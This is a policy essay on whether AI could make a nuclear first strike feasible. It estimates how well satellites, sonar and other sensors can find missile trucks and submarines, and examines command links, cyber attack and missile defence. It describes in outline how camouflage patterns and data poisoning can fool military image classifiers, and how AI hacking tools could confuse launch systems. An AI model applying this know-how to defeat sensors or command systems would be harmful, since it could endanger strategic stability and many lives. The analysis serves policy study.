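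Software can avoid some of that loss by continually updating a map of where each truck might be, instead of requiring sensors to agree. A faint radio signal makes it more likely that a truck is in a particular valley, and a clear image of an empty road rules that road out. This is probably the most valuable thing AI could do for an attacker, because no single sensor sees everything and a human team would struggle to update such a map for a hundred trucks at once.

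The attacker must also judge whether to trust the map. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that recognised missiles well when it had learned from pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that test was reported in 2021, but it is still difficult to test a program against camouflage that an enemy has never shown in peacetime.

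### The cost of watching at all hours

Satellites that take ordinary photographs need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in less than 1 per cent of hours.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but in one mode they detect only moving vehicles, so they lose track of a truck when it parks. In another mode they can produce detailed images of stationary objects, but only of a small area at a time. A 2007 Congressional Budget Office study, which Fetter and Sankaran summarise, found that 21 military radar satellites would cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years, yet could image a given area at one-metre resolution only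 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would take 88 satellites.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated different sets of satellites and estimated how often they would detect missile trucks. He then tracked how uncertain the attacker would be about each truck's location and calculated how many warheads would cover the places it might have reached. He found that tracking a force of trucks would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat the system.

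Satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, whereas the extra military satellites in the 2007 study would have cost about $1 billion apiece. But each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching one large satellite would still cost $500 million to $1 billion. The main advantage of many small satellites is shorter gaps between passes. According to Fetter and Sankaran, launch costs have also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

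Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make such systems cheap enough to build on the necessary scale. If so, MacDonald's price would no longer be much of an obstacle. MacDonald's argument about countermeasures would still stand, because it depends on whether the satellites can see the trucks, not on what the satellites cost.

### How launchers stay hidden

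Satellites follow predictable orbits, so missile crews know when none are overhead. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, an unsigned plan for research on tracking mobile missiles, points out that gaps of tens of minutes would let trucks move tens of kilometres unseen and hide before the next satellite arrived. After a 20-minute gap, a truck driving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 1,250 km². If it hides successfully, the attacker loses track of it, and each later gap can make the search harder. The proposal criticises Lieber and Press for underestimating this problem.

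MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, similarly argues that earlier studies assumed crews would operate their launchers badly, and that crews who move at the right times could keep their missiles survivable today without new equipment. This is persuasive for a well-trained force with plenty of roads and hiding places, but it depends on crews following their movement schedule in a crisis, perhaps after their communications have failed.

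Netting can hide a parked launcher from cameras, and tunnels can hide it from radar too. Decoys make the attacker spend weapons on worthless targets. If each launcher has four indistinguishable decoys, the attacker needs five times as many warheads. Launchers can also be disguised as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like a common type of lorry. There were hundreds of thousands of these lorries on Soviet roads, and Fetter and Sankaran think nobody could have told the missile carriers from the real ones, even in the sharpest satellite images.

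AI can make these tricks more effective. It could plan the movements of dozens of launchers around hundreds of satellite passes, or generate fake radio traffic for cheap decoy transmitters, with hundreds of decoys for each real transmitter. The defender could also train its own image classifier and adjust its camouflage until the classifier failed to recognize the launchers. Researchers have found that patterns designed to fool one neural network often fool others, even when the designer doesn't know how those networks work. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) also lists data poisoning, which means corrupting the attacker's training data.

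None of these methods is sure to work. Fetter and Sankaran report that researchers have broken many proposed defences against such deception, but that researchers have not found a deception that beats every system. The defender has an advantage in timing, however, because it can keep its best camouflage for war. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles that broke apart in flight confused American Patriot missile defences, and engineers had to make eleven software changes before the system worked. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have no time to make such changes.

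The defender could also jam the satellites, interfere with their software or shoot them down. Losing a few satellites from a set of 50 would reopen gaps in coverage, while a network of thousands could keep working despite many losses, and the attacker could replace the lost satellites quickly. Attacking satellites during a crisis would be dangerous because the other side might take it as the start of a nuclear war.

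*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) examines whether a radar satellite system that the United States was then proposing could track China's DF-31 missile trucks. Li doubted that it could if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but also thought that the trucks might not survive an attack by an arsenal as large as America's. Neither government could be completely confident of the outcome.

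### What past searches found

Most strategists at RAND in the 1950s underestimated what American intelligence knew about Soviet bomber bases. They thought the United States did not know where the bases were, but American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had combined their accounts with wartime photographs and flights over Soviet territory. From 1960, satellites could photograph the whole country. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses this history to argue that analysts have made the same mistake about mobile missiles, which the United States tracked partly by intercepting radio signals.

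That is a good reason not to assume from public studies alone that trucks are safe. But Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

The recent wars with Iran provide the best evidence of how well modern forces can destroy mobile missiles. In 1991, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted in Hvylya's *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed*, considers Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran arguably the first to destroy enemy missile trucks from the air on a large scale. He credits prewar intelligence on the trucks' bases and routes, and what was probably a large number of drones overhead. Drones can attack within minutes of a sighting, before a truck can move far.

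Progress in destroying Iran's missile launchers was much slower after the early successes of the 2026 war. In mid-March, Israeli officials said about two-thirds of the launchers had been destroyed, but The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that this figure had barely changed after another week of intensive bombing. In early April, after more than a month of war, American intelligence believed Iran still had about half its launchers, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026). Israel National News said many had survived because of "missile cities", networks of tunnels and caves that Iran had built over decades.

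The two estimates may differ partly because they count different things. The American total may include launchers that bombing buried but did not destroy, as KQ2 noted when it carried CNN's report. Burying a launcher disables it only temporarily. By early May, Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, launchers and underground facilities, according to classified American assessments described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

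Nuclear warheads would collapse tunnels that conventional bombs only block, so Iran's survival rate overstates how many missiles would survive a nuclear first strike. But the attackers also had advantages over Iran that they would not have against Russia or China. They flew drones over Iran for weeks and could try again the next day, while a nuclear first strike would have to destroy almost all its targets within about an hour, with the defender's air defences still working.

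### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. On average, one launcher survives. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 are destroyed is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The same is true of silos. The attack that left an average of about one silo out of 300 intact has a 69 per cent chance of leaving at least one. An attacker can therefore face a large risk even when the average looks like complete success.

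In the earlier worked example, the retaliation probability needed to deter an attack was about 1 per cent in calm times and about 50 per cent in the severe crisis. If any surviving launcher meant certain and unacceptable retaliation, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers to get below the first threshold, and about a 99.3 per cent chance to get below the second. Both figures are far higher than the Iranian campaign achieved. However, a surviving launcher does not guarantee retaliation, because it still has to receive an order and get its missile through.

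The defender can lose much of this advantage by keeping its trucks in garrison, because a garrison is a fixed target at a known location and a few warheads could destroy every launcher parked there. If 90 of the 100 launchers are in garrison, the attacker has to hunt for only ten. With a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of those ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. That is about the same as if all 100 were dispersed and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. Sending the trucks out in a crisis would restore their protection, but satellites might detect the preparations, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who expected war could be tempted to strike before the trucks left.

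How many launchers survive also depends on geography. Lieber and Press analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads and found its launchers vulnerable, but Ludvik notes that they concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) continued the dispute in the journal that had published the original article. On land, the case for a new era of counterforce is strongest against silos and against small forces with few roads, and weakest against large, dispersed forces of truck-mounted missiles.

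A government that doubts its camouflage can also build more launchers. Doubling the force to 200 raises the chance of at least one survivor from 63 to 87 per cent, even if the attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says that the United States, China and Russia are sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and warns that this could drive an arms race. Lieber and Press oppose further cuts to nuclear arsenals because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

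*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled China's ability to retaliate against a Soviet strike in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu concluded that China must have a very low standard for what is enough to deter an attack.

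## Estimating whether missile submarines can still hide

An attacker that destroyed every silo and truck would still face the submarines at sea. Seawater blocks radar, and it blocks light within a few hundred metres, so navies search mainly by sound. Low-frequency sound travels furthest, but changes in temperature and depth bend it, and the seabed scatters it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites measurements near China's Hainan Island in which a small change of direction weakened a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000.

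Detection ranges vary widely. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick reproduces estimated how far American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, which is 250 km wide. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a large array on the seabed would detect it at 5 to 63 km. If the submarine sped up, the range could rise to as much as 49 km for the towed array and 90 km for the seabed array, which is one reason missile submarines patrol slowly.

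Detecting submarines by sound is also getting harder in many places. Stefanick reports that shipping noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has recently risen about tenfold per decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated sound in the North Atlantic and western Pacific and found that climate change is shrinking detection ranges in most areas.

### Finding every submarine at once

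An attacker that detects a submarine must then track it until the strike and sink it at about the same time as all the others.

Stefanick works through an example in which ten American attack submarines search 3 million square kilometres of sea for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines near their home ports. The assumptions favour the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each target is in, their sonar detects every target within 10 km and never gives a false alarm, and nobody interferes. Two hunters moving at 10 km/h would still take 63 days to sweep one target's area.

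If the target stayed still, they would be certain to find it in that time. But a moving submarine can move into water they have already searched, so the chance of finding it after t days is about 1 − e^(−t/63), or roughly 60 per cent after 60 days and 95 per cent after 180. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180.

The hunters must then follow each submarine they find. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source. A pursuer must manoeuvre to work out the distance, which is difficult unless it can move faster than its target while staying quiet.

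Three hours after an attacker loses contact with a submarine travelling at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 km². Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could sink a submarine within about 3.6 km, so covering that area would take more than 70 of them. If the attacker knew the submarine's exact position when launching a weapon with a 30-minute flight, the submarine could move only 5 km before it arrived, and four charges would be enough. Destroying a truck that could drive in any direction for the same half hour would take at least 100 warheads. Submarines are much worse than trucks at escaping once found, so their survival depends almost entirely on staying hidden.

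Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of tracking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of tracking all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which leaves a 34 per cent chance that at least one escapes. If the attacker then has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each submarine it tracks, the chance that at least one survives rises to 57 per cent.

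In the earlier worked example, a 34 per cent chance of retaliation was more than enough to deter an attack in calm times but too low in a severe crisis. To push that chance below the calm threshold of 1 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.75 per cent chance of tracking and sinking each submarine. To push it below the crisis threshold of about 50 per cent, the attacker would need only about 84 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent for each of 100 missile trucks, because fewer targets mean fewer chances to fail. Britain, with one submarine at sea, would have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping it if an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of tracking and sinking it.

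The outcomes may not be independent either. A new sensor that works against one submarine will probably work against others of the same design. If the attacker always tracked either all four or none, the chance that at least one escapes would fall from 34 per cent to 10 per cent.

### How many warheads one missed submarine carries

Winter-Levy's figure of up to 200 warheads is close to the most an American submarine could carry before arms control reduced its load. The Ohio class originally had 24 missiles, and PolicyRisk, a policy website, lists up to eight warheads per missile, or 192 in total. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the New START treaty cut the number of missiles to 20, for a maximum of 160 warheads.

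Each submarine still usually carries 80 to 100 warheads, but Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the United States could add warheads from storage now that the treaty has expired. Submarines in the next US class will have only 16 missile tubes each, so with eight warheads per missile, each could carry at most 128.

The difference between 100 warheads and 200 matters little to deterrence unless the attacker has a missile defence that could stop 100 but not 200.

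### What AI adds to sonar

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that analysts most often say will expose submarines. He found that only one, using AI to process passive sonar, would improve detection, and he called the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He considered a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

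AI is useful for finding submarines because navies collect more sound than people can analyse. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) quotes the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal, who argues that submarine hunters already have plenty of good sensors and struggle mainly to sort the data. A neural network can learn to pick out the faint, regular sounds of a submarine's machinery among ships, whales and waves. Stefanick notes that combining neural networks with models of ocean physics gives the best results, but that performance still declines when the submarine is quiet relative to background noise.

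If sound spreads evenly in all directions, software that can detect a signal half as strong increases the detection range by about 40 per cent. In Stefanick's search, that would raise the range from 10 to 14 km. A 77 per cent chance of finding all five submarines would then take about 127 days of searching instead of 180. That would be valuable to a navy, but the search would still be far too slow for a surprise attack.

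As in the search for missile trucks, more sensitive software creates more false alarms, which tracking software can link into convincing tracks of submarines that don't exist. One remedy is to combine the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether anything is there. This works better in noisy water but requires far more communication, which the defender can jam or cut. Stefanick also cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program fails even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could reduce false alarms, but it couldn't recover information the sensors never collected.

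### Radar and lasers from orbit

Satellites could search the whole ocean for submarines without a rough starting location. Radar cannot see a submerged submarine, but it might detect the disturbance its wake makes at the surface. The United States and the Soviet Union studied this intensively from the 1970s. The disturbance is strongest when a submarine moves fast near the surface in calm weather, but missile submarines move slowly at depth. AI could learn to recognise these disturbances, but Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites can reliably detect a deep, slow submarine without many false alarms.

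Laser sensing, or lidar, sends a pulse of light into the water and looks for a reflection. It works even if the submarine is stationary. The *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* from CSIS reports that an American programme reached a depth of 200 metres, and Pimpale says China is working towards 500.

A laser searching from orbit would have to be very powerful. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 km per second would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide submarine three times in one pass. At one joule per pulse, that requires a two-kilowatt laser, a fifth as powerful as the smallest laser weapons. The laser would also detect any other object 10 metres across. AI could rule out some of these objects, but a defender could plant decoys to add more.

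Clouds also block the laser. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day, which is a fair point if there are few targets. But if each of four submarines is under cloud half the time, and the weather over each is independent, all four will be under clear sky about 6 per cent of the time. If each is under cloud 70 per cent of the time, the figure falls below 1 per cent. The submarines could also dive below the laser's reach.

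In an earlier talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez concluded that detecting nuclear-powered missile submarines (SSBNs) with space-based sensors or lidar would require advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future.

### Magnetic, quantum and neutrino sensors

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an ordinary sensor can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at 6 km takes a sensor 216 times as sensitive. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) reports that researchers expect superconducting quantum sensors to reach that distance. It also notes that sonar already reaches further and cites an assessment that quantum technology will have little impact on missile submarines.

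*Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) is more optimistic about detection, suggesting that quantum sensors could cancel out submarines' decades-old stealth advantage. But detecting a submarine at 60 km would require another thousandfold improvement in sensitivity, and at that level natural magnetic variations and decoys would become more of a problem. AI could help filter these out, but it cannot change how quickly the submarine's magnetic field weakens with distance. These sensors are more useful for confirming a contact than for searching an ocean.

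No shielding can stop the vast numbers of neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits, but nearly all of them also pass through detectors. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) modelled a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar. It would register only about 1.6 particles from a submarine passing at 18 knots and would detect about half of such passages. A submarine at half that speed would produce about a quarter of the signal. Across the much wider gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, about 80 detectors would still give a weaker signal than the single one at Gibraltar.

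Pimpale is more hopeful because a newer kind of detector has picked up reactor neutrinos with only 3 kg of material, and speculative quantum effects might shrink detectors much further. Hallsjö's model assumes established detector types, so it does not rule out these smaller detectors. But Pimpale concedes that nobody knows whether the most powerful version is physically possible.

### Underwater drones

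Drones could search for submarines or follow them after they leave port. Drones are cheaper than attack submarines, and AI could let them navigate, avoid obstacles and interpret sonar without a crew. Their main weaknesses are energy and communication. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system. The drone could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h but only 560 km at 19 km/h. Even at the slower speed, it would run out of energy in about 12 days, while a missile submarine can stay submerged for months.

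Drones could follow a submarine in relays, but nobody would know in advance where the next one had to be, so they would have to be spread across the whole patrol area. Stefanick calculates that an area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones if they could signal to each other over 10 km, with more in transit or under repair. With a range of 50 km, about 4,000 would be enough. But a signal loud enough to carry even 10 km would probably alert the submarine, and making the drones smarter would not make that signal easier to hide.

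### The Cold War precedent

Missile submarines have been vulnerable before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy laid lines of underwater microphones there as part of a network called SOSUS. A layer of deep water carried the submarines' noise for hundreds of miles, which let the Navy estimate their rough positions. Aircraft and attack submarines then closed in on them.

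By the 1980s, longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay in protected waters near home, known as bastions. The United States responded with towed microphones, intercepted communications and attack submarines that followed Soviet submarines from port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In their history of the search for Soviet bases, mobile missiles and submarines, Long and Green argue that scholars have underestimated these successes.

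This history is good reason to be wary of claims that submarines are permanently invulnerable, especially since the best tracking methods were secret at the time. But the American advantage depended on noisy Soviet submarines, narrow passages and a large fleet of hunters. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Stefanick thinks the Navy is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

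### How the same sensors protect submarines

Stefanick argues that new sensors will help defenders more than attackers, mostly because defenders can use them close to home. A navy guarding its own bastion can connect seabed sensors to shore by cable and recharge drones nearby. It can also use loud active sonar, which detects echoes from even a silent submarine, while an intruder has to stay quiet. The defender can record local noise year-round, which gives its AI better training data.

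An attack submarine searching a bastion tries to find missile submarines before the defender's sensors find it. If the sensors tend to find intruders three times as fast as the attack submarine finds missile submarines, there is a 75 per cent chance that the attack submarine will be found first. Even after the attack submarine finds a missile submarine, its target can lead it past hidden sensors, a tactic called delousing.

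The balance differs between countries:

- **United States:** Its submarines are probably the quietest in the world and patrol an area about ten times as large as the Russian or Chinese bastions. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea for at least the next 20 years.
- **Russia:** Its newest submarines are approaching American levels of quietness. It is installing seabed sensors and developing a drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine. Finland's entry into NATO has put alliance territory within 200 km of important northern bases.
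- **China:** Its submarines are probably noisier, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be confident of finding them once a crisis began. In a war over Taiwan, the attack submarines needed to follow them would also be needed against Chinese warships.

China's position is probably the weakest of the three. Kristensen and Korda report that one Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads, so an attacker striking by surprise might have to find only one armed submarine. China has refitted its submarines with longer-range missiles, which should let them threaten more targets from protected waters, as Soviet submarines did in the 1980s.

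China is also trying to find other countries' submarines. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a planned network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. The network could make those waters much more dangerous for American attack submarines. But American missile submarines can stay out of the area because their missiles have a range of thousands of miles.

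### Could a large lead in AI change the result?

Pimpale accepts that no single technology would expose submarines and that several have hard physical limits, but suggests that a country with much better AI might find submarines by combining technologies. In a scenario set in the mid-2030s, AI does most of the design and integration work, and the leading country builds radar and laser satellites, drones and software to merge their data within two to four years. New submarines would take at least five to seven years, so the defender could not replace its fleet in time.

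This argument is a sound objection to Stefanick's forecast, which assumes that the major powers' sensors will improve at roughly the same pace. A defender several years behind might not know what the attacker could detect. Still, some countermeasures don't require a technological lead. The defender could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, send its submarines deeper or put more of them to sea. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of tracking each submarine, increasing the number at sea from four to eight would still raise the chance that at least one escapes from 34 to 57 per cent.

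Building more satellites is also less useful against submarines than against trucks. A truck on an open road is visible whenever a suitable satellite passes, so closing the gaps in coverage helps a lot. A deep, slow submarine may leave no detectable trace at the surface. If there is a faint trace, combining 100 independent images could make it stand out about ten times as clearly from random noise, but the submarine and the sea would both move between images, making them harder to combine. AI that made satellites much cheaper would not solve this problem unless it also helped find a stronger signal.

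Keeping the radar secret would also be difficult. Pimpale suggests hiding it on communications satellites such as Starlink or China's Qianfan, but radar has to transmit, and the defender could detect the transmissions.

Pimpale also argues that an attacker might not need to find every submarine if it could block their orders, sink them after their first launch or intercept their missiles. That would make the search easier, but the attacker would then need several other untested systems to work on the same day.

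In 2025, City St George's, University of London, published an article forecasting that AI-linked sensors could make the oceans largely transparent by the 2030s. Sanchez and Stefanick are more persuasive because they examine what each sensor can physically detect. If a demonstration showed that satellites could repeatedly find a deep, slow submarine whose crew was trying to hide, that would be strong evidence against their conclusions.

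## Estimating whether retaliation is ordered and gets through

A hidden submarine cannot retaliate if its crew never receives an order to fire, and its missiles will not deter an attacker that can shoot them all down. An attacker that expects its first strike to miss some weapons might therefore try to disable the defender's command system, build missile defences, or both.

### How an order reaches a launcher

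More is public about the American command system than about Russia's or China's. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the American system would respond to an imagined attack. Infrared satellites spot the heat of the enemy's missile engines, and ground radars then pick up the missiles. Officers want both kinds of sensor to agree, because either can be wrong. They hold a series of emergency conferences, which bring in the president and senior commanders. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses from a set of prepared strikes. The Pentagon's command centre sends that choice to the forces as a short encrypted message, using several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and at least two people must act together to launch.

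An attacker could blind the defender's satellites, feed false data into its warning system, kill the president or cut the links that carry the order to retaliate. How much each of these would help the attacker depends on when the defender plans to retaliate.

A government that launches on warning has to finish the whole sequence before the attacking warheads land. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Pimpale cites an estimate that Russian leaders would need at least 15 of those minutes to absorb the warning and decide. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, so the defender could lose its silos before its leaders had decided whether to launch, even if its command system worked perfectly.

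A government that waits out the attack has no such deadline. An hour's delay makes little difference to a submarine that can stay hidden for months. To prevent retaliation, the attacker must either permanently disable the command system or use the delay to destroy more weapons.

| Weapon | Main routes for an order | How an attacker might block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missiles in silos | Buried cables, radio from command aircraft | Delay the order until warheads hit the silos |
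| Missile trucks | Satellites and radio | Disable the satellites, jam the radio |
| Submarines | Very low frequency radio from ground stations and aircraft | Bomb the stations, destroy the aircraft on the ground, jam the signal |

Submarine-launched weapons are the most likely to survive a first strike, but they are also the hardest to reach with an order. Only very low radio frequencies penetrate seawater, and a submarine has to come within tens of metres of the surface to receive a launch order. The ground stations that transmit these orders are large and easy to bomb. The United States also has aircraft that trail long antennas, but according to Pimpale it stopped keeping them constantly in the air in 1991, so a surprise attack would probably catch them on the ground. Even in flight, they transmit with only about a ninth of a ground station's power, and an attacker might jam them.

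Silos are easier to keep connected than submarines because burying more cables is cheap. Beyond some number of cables, bombing the silos costs the attacker less than cutting every cable. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines but would struggle to cut off well-wired silos.

### Killing leaders and cutting relays

Killing the president would not end the chain of command. Hays describes an airborne command post where a senior officer can direct nuclear operations if the command centres on the ground fail, under classified rules for passing on authority. The aircraft's crew can also launch land-based missiles by radio. A strike on the leadership would kill the people best placed to surrender. Pimpale guesses that it would also delay retaliation by about ten minutes, but admits that the real figure is secret. That delay could be long enough to spare the attacker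 retaliation from missiles in silos, but not from submarines.

Leaders who reach a deep bunker may survive. Lalwani says that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale is less sure, estimating that an earth-penetrating bomb the United States once planned could have destroyed targets 480 to 850 metres down, depending on how the tunnels were lined. He estimates that a bomb eight times as powerful could destroy even Russia's Mount Yamantau complex, at 914 metres. But existing designs are so heavy that only bombers can carry them, and bombers would have to cross the defender's airspace first, and AI does little to change this.

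Redundancy protects the rest of the system. Suppose a country has five ways of sending an order to its submarines and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of cutting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 59 per cent chance of cutting all five, so the order has a 41 per cent chance of getting through. To reduce that chance to below 1 per cent, the earlier example's threshold for deterrence in calm times, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance of cutting each route.

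The calculation fails if the routes share a weakness. If all five ran the same faulty software, a single attack with a 90 per cent chance of success would leave the order only a 10 per cent chance of getting through. Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to guard against this by using different frequencies and software, and in some places no digital technology.

Warning satellites have been a weak point because there were so few of them. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large American ones "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is now adding many smaller satellites in several orbits, so that it could still detect an attack after losing a few. But Hays points out that the old satellites passed a strict certification for nuclear use and many of the new ones have not, so officers may not know how far to trust their data in a crisis. An attacker could exploit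 that doubt with false signals.

### What AI changes in a cyber attack

AI could help an attacker more against software than against bunkers or antennas. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but could use such tools to confuse or delay it, or to make officers distrust their screens.

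So by late 2026 a capable attacker can plausibly turn a flaw into a working attack much faster than it could two years earlier. It still has to learn what software the other side runs and find a way in. Many nuclear networks are not connected to the internet, which makes access slow and risky, though the Stuxnet virus did spread to systems isolated in this way. Old analogue equipment offers little to hack. According to Hays, the danger is growing where engineers connect this equipment to new digital components, as the United States is now doing.

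The defender can use the same tools and has the advantage of owning the code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. But repairs may lag behind discoveries, because any change to a certified nuclear system probably needs careful checking before it goes into service.

Testing is a harder problem for the attacker. Winter-Levy notes that the attacker cannot try its malware on the real network, because the attempt might look like the start of a first strike. It has to test on a model instead, and the model's accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about a closely guarded network. The attacker also needs lasting access to have the malware in place on the chosen day, and the longer the malware stays, the more likely the defender is to notice it and patch the flaw it exploits. AI could build a better model from the same information, but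 it could not supply facts about the network that the attacker lacks.

An attacker that was 95 per cent sure its malware would block the order to retaliate would still face a 5 per cent chance that the order went out. If weapons had survived and could reach their targets, that chance would be five times the risk needed to deter the attacker in calm times. Tampering with warning data could also backfire. A defender whose screens went blank or showed false missile tracks might send its trucks out of their garrisons, or launch.

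### Letters of last resort

British submarines can retaliate even if every link to London fails. If the commander judges that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he or she opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry such letters. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose by different means.

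An attacker cannot know whether the letter orders retaliation. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, r is also about 50 per cent, provided the submarine survives and its warheads get through. That is fifty times the threshold in calm times and about equal to the threshold in the severe crisis. Destroying the command system therefore does much less to prevent British retaliation than finding the one submarine at sea would.

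### Missile defence and decoys

If the order gets through, the attacker's last protection is to shoot down what the defender launches. The attacker can hit a missile while its engines are burning, or hit the warheads as they coast through space or fall back into the atmosphere. The last stage lasts less than 30 seconds, and a battery that intercepts warheads then can protect only a small area. The main American system attacks warheads in space, where they may spend 20 minutes.

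Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon shaped like a warhead follows the same path as a real one. Its makers can also give it a similar radar and heat signature. Telling balloons from warheads is called discrimination, and without it the defender wastes interceptors on balloons.

AI could help tell warheads from decoys by combining readings from many sensors and detecting small differences in how objects move or cool. But Winter-Levy points out that the software would need large amounts of reliable data on enemy decoys, which enemies have good reason to hide. They could also corrupt the data by staging misleading behaviour in their missile tests. Pimpale suggests getting better data by hitting each object with a laser pulse. The pulse would boil off a little of the surface, and the recoil would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. No country has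 deployed such a system.

### What 44 interceptors can stop

According to Pimpale, the American system has 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, each with a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Suppose the United States strikes first and the victim fires back with 20 surviving warheads and no decoys. If the Americans fire four interceptors at each warhead, they can engage only 11. Each of the 11 has a 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, chance of getting past all four interceptors, so on average about half a warhead gets through. The nine warheads they could not engage also arrive, for a total of about 9 or 10.

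Spreading the interceptors more thinly, with two or three fired at every warhead, would cut the average number of warheads arriving to about 3.6. But the chance of stopping all 20 would still be only 2 per cent. The table gives results for other numbers of surviving warheads, assuming the 44 interceptors are spread as evenly as possible and fail independently.

| Surviving warheads | Average number arriving | Chance at least one arrives | Same chance if each interceptor were 80% reliable |
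| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 28% | 1% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 98% | 50% |
| 50 | 26 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On these figures, the present system is nearly useless against 20 warheads but quite good against five. Better software could make a large difference against attacks between those sizes. With 10 warheads, raising interceptor reliability from 55 to 80 per cent cuts the chance that at least one gets through from 28 per cent to 1 per cent.

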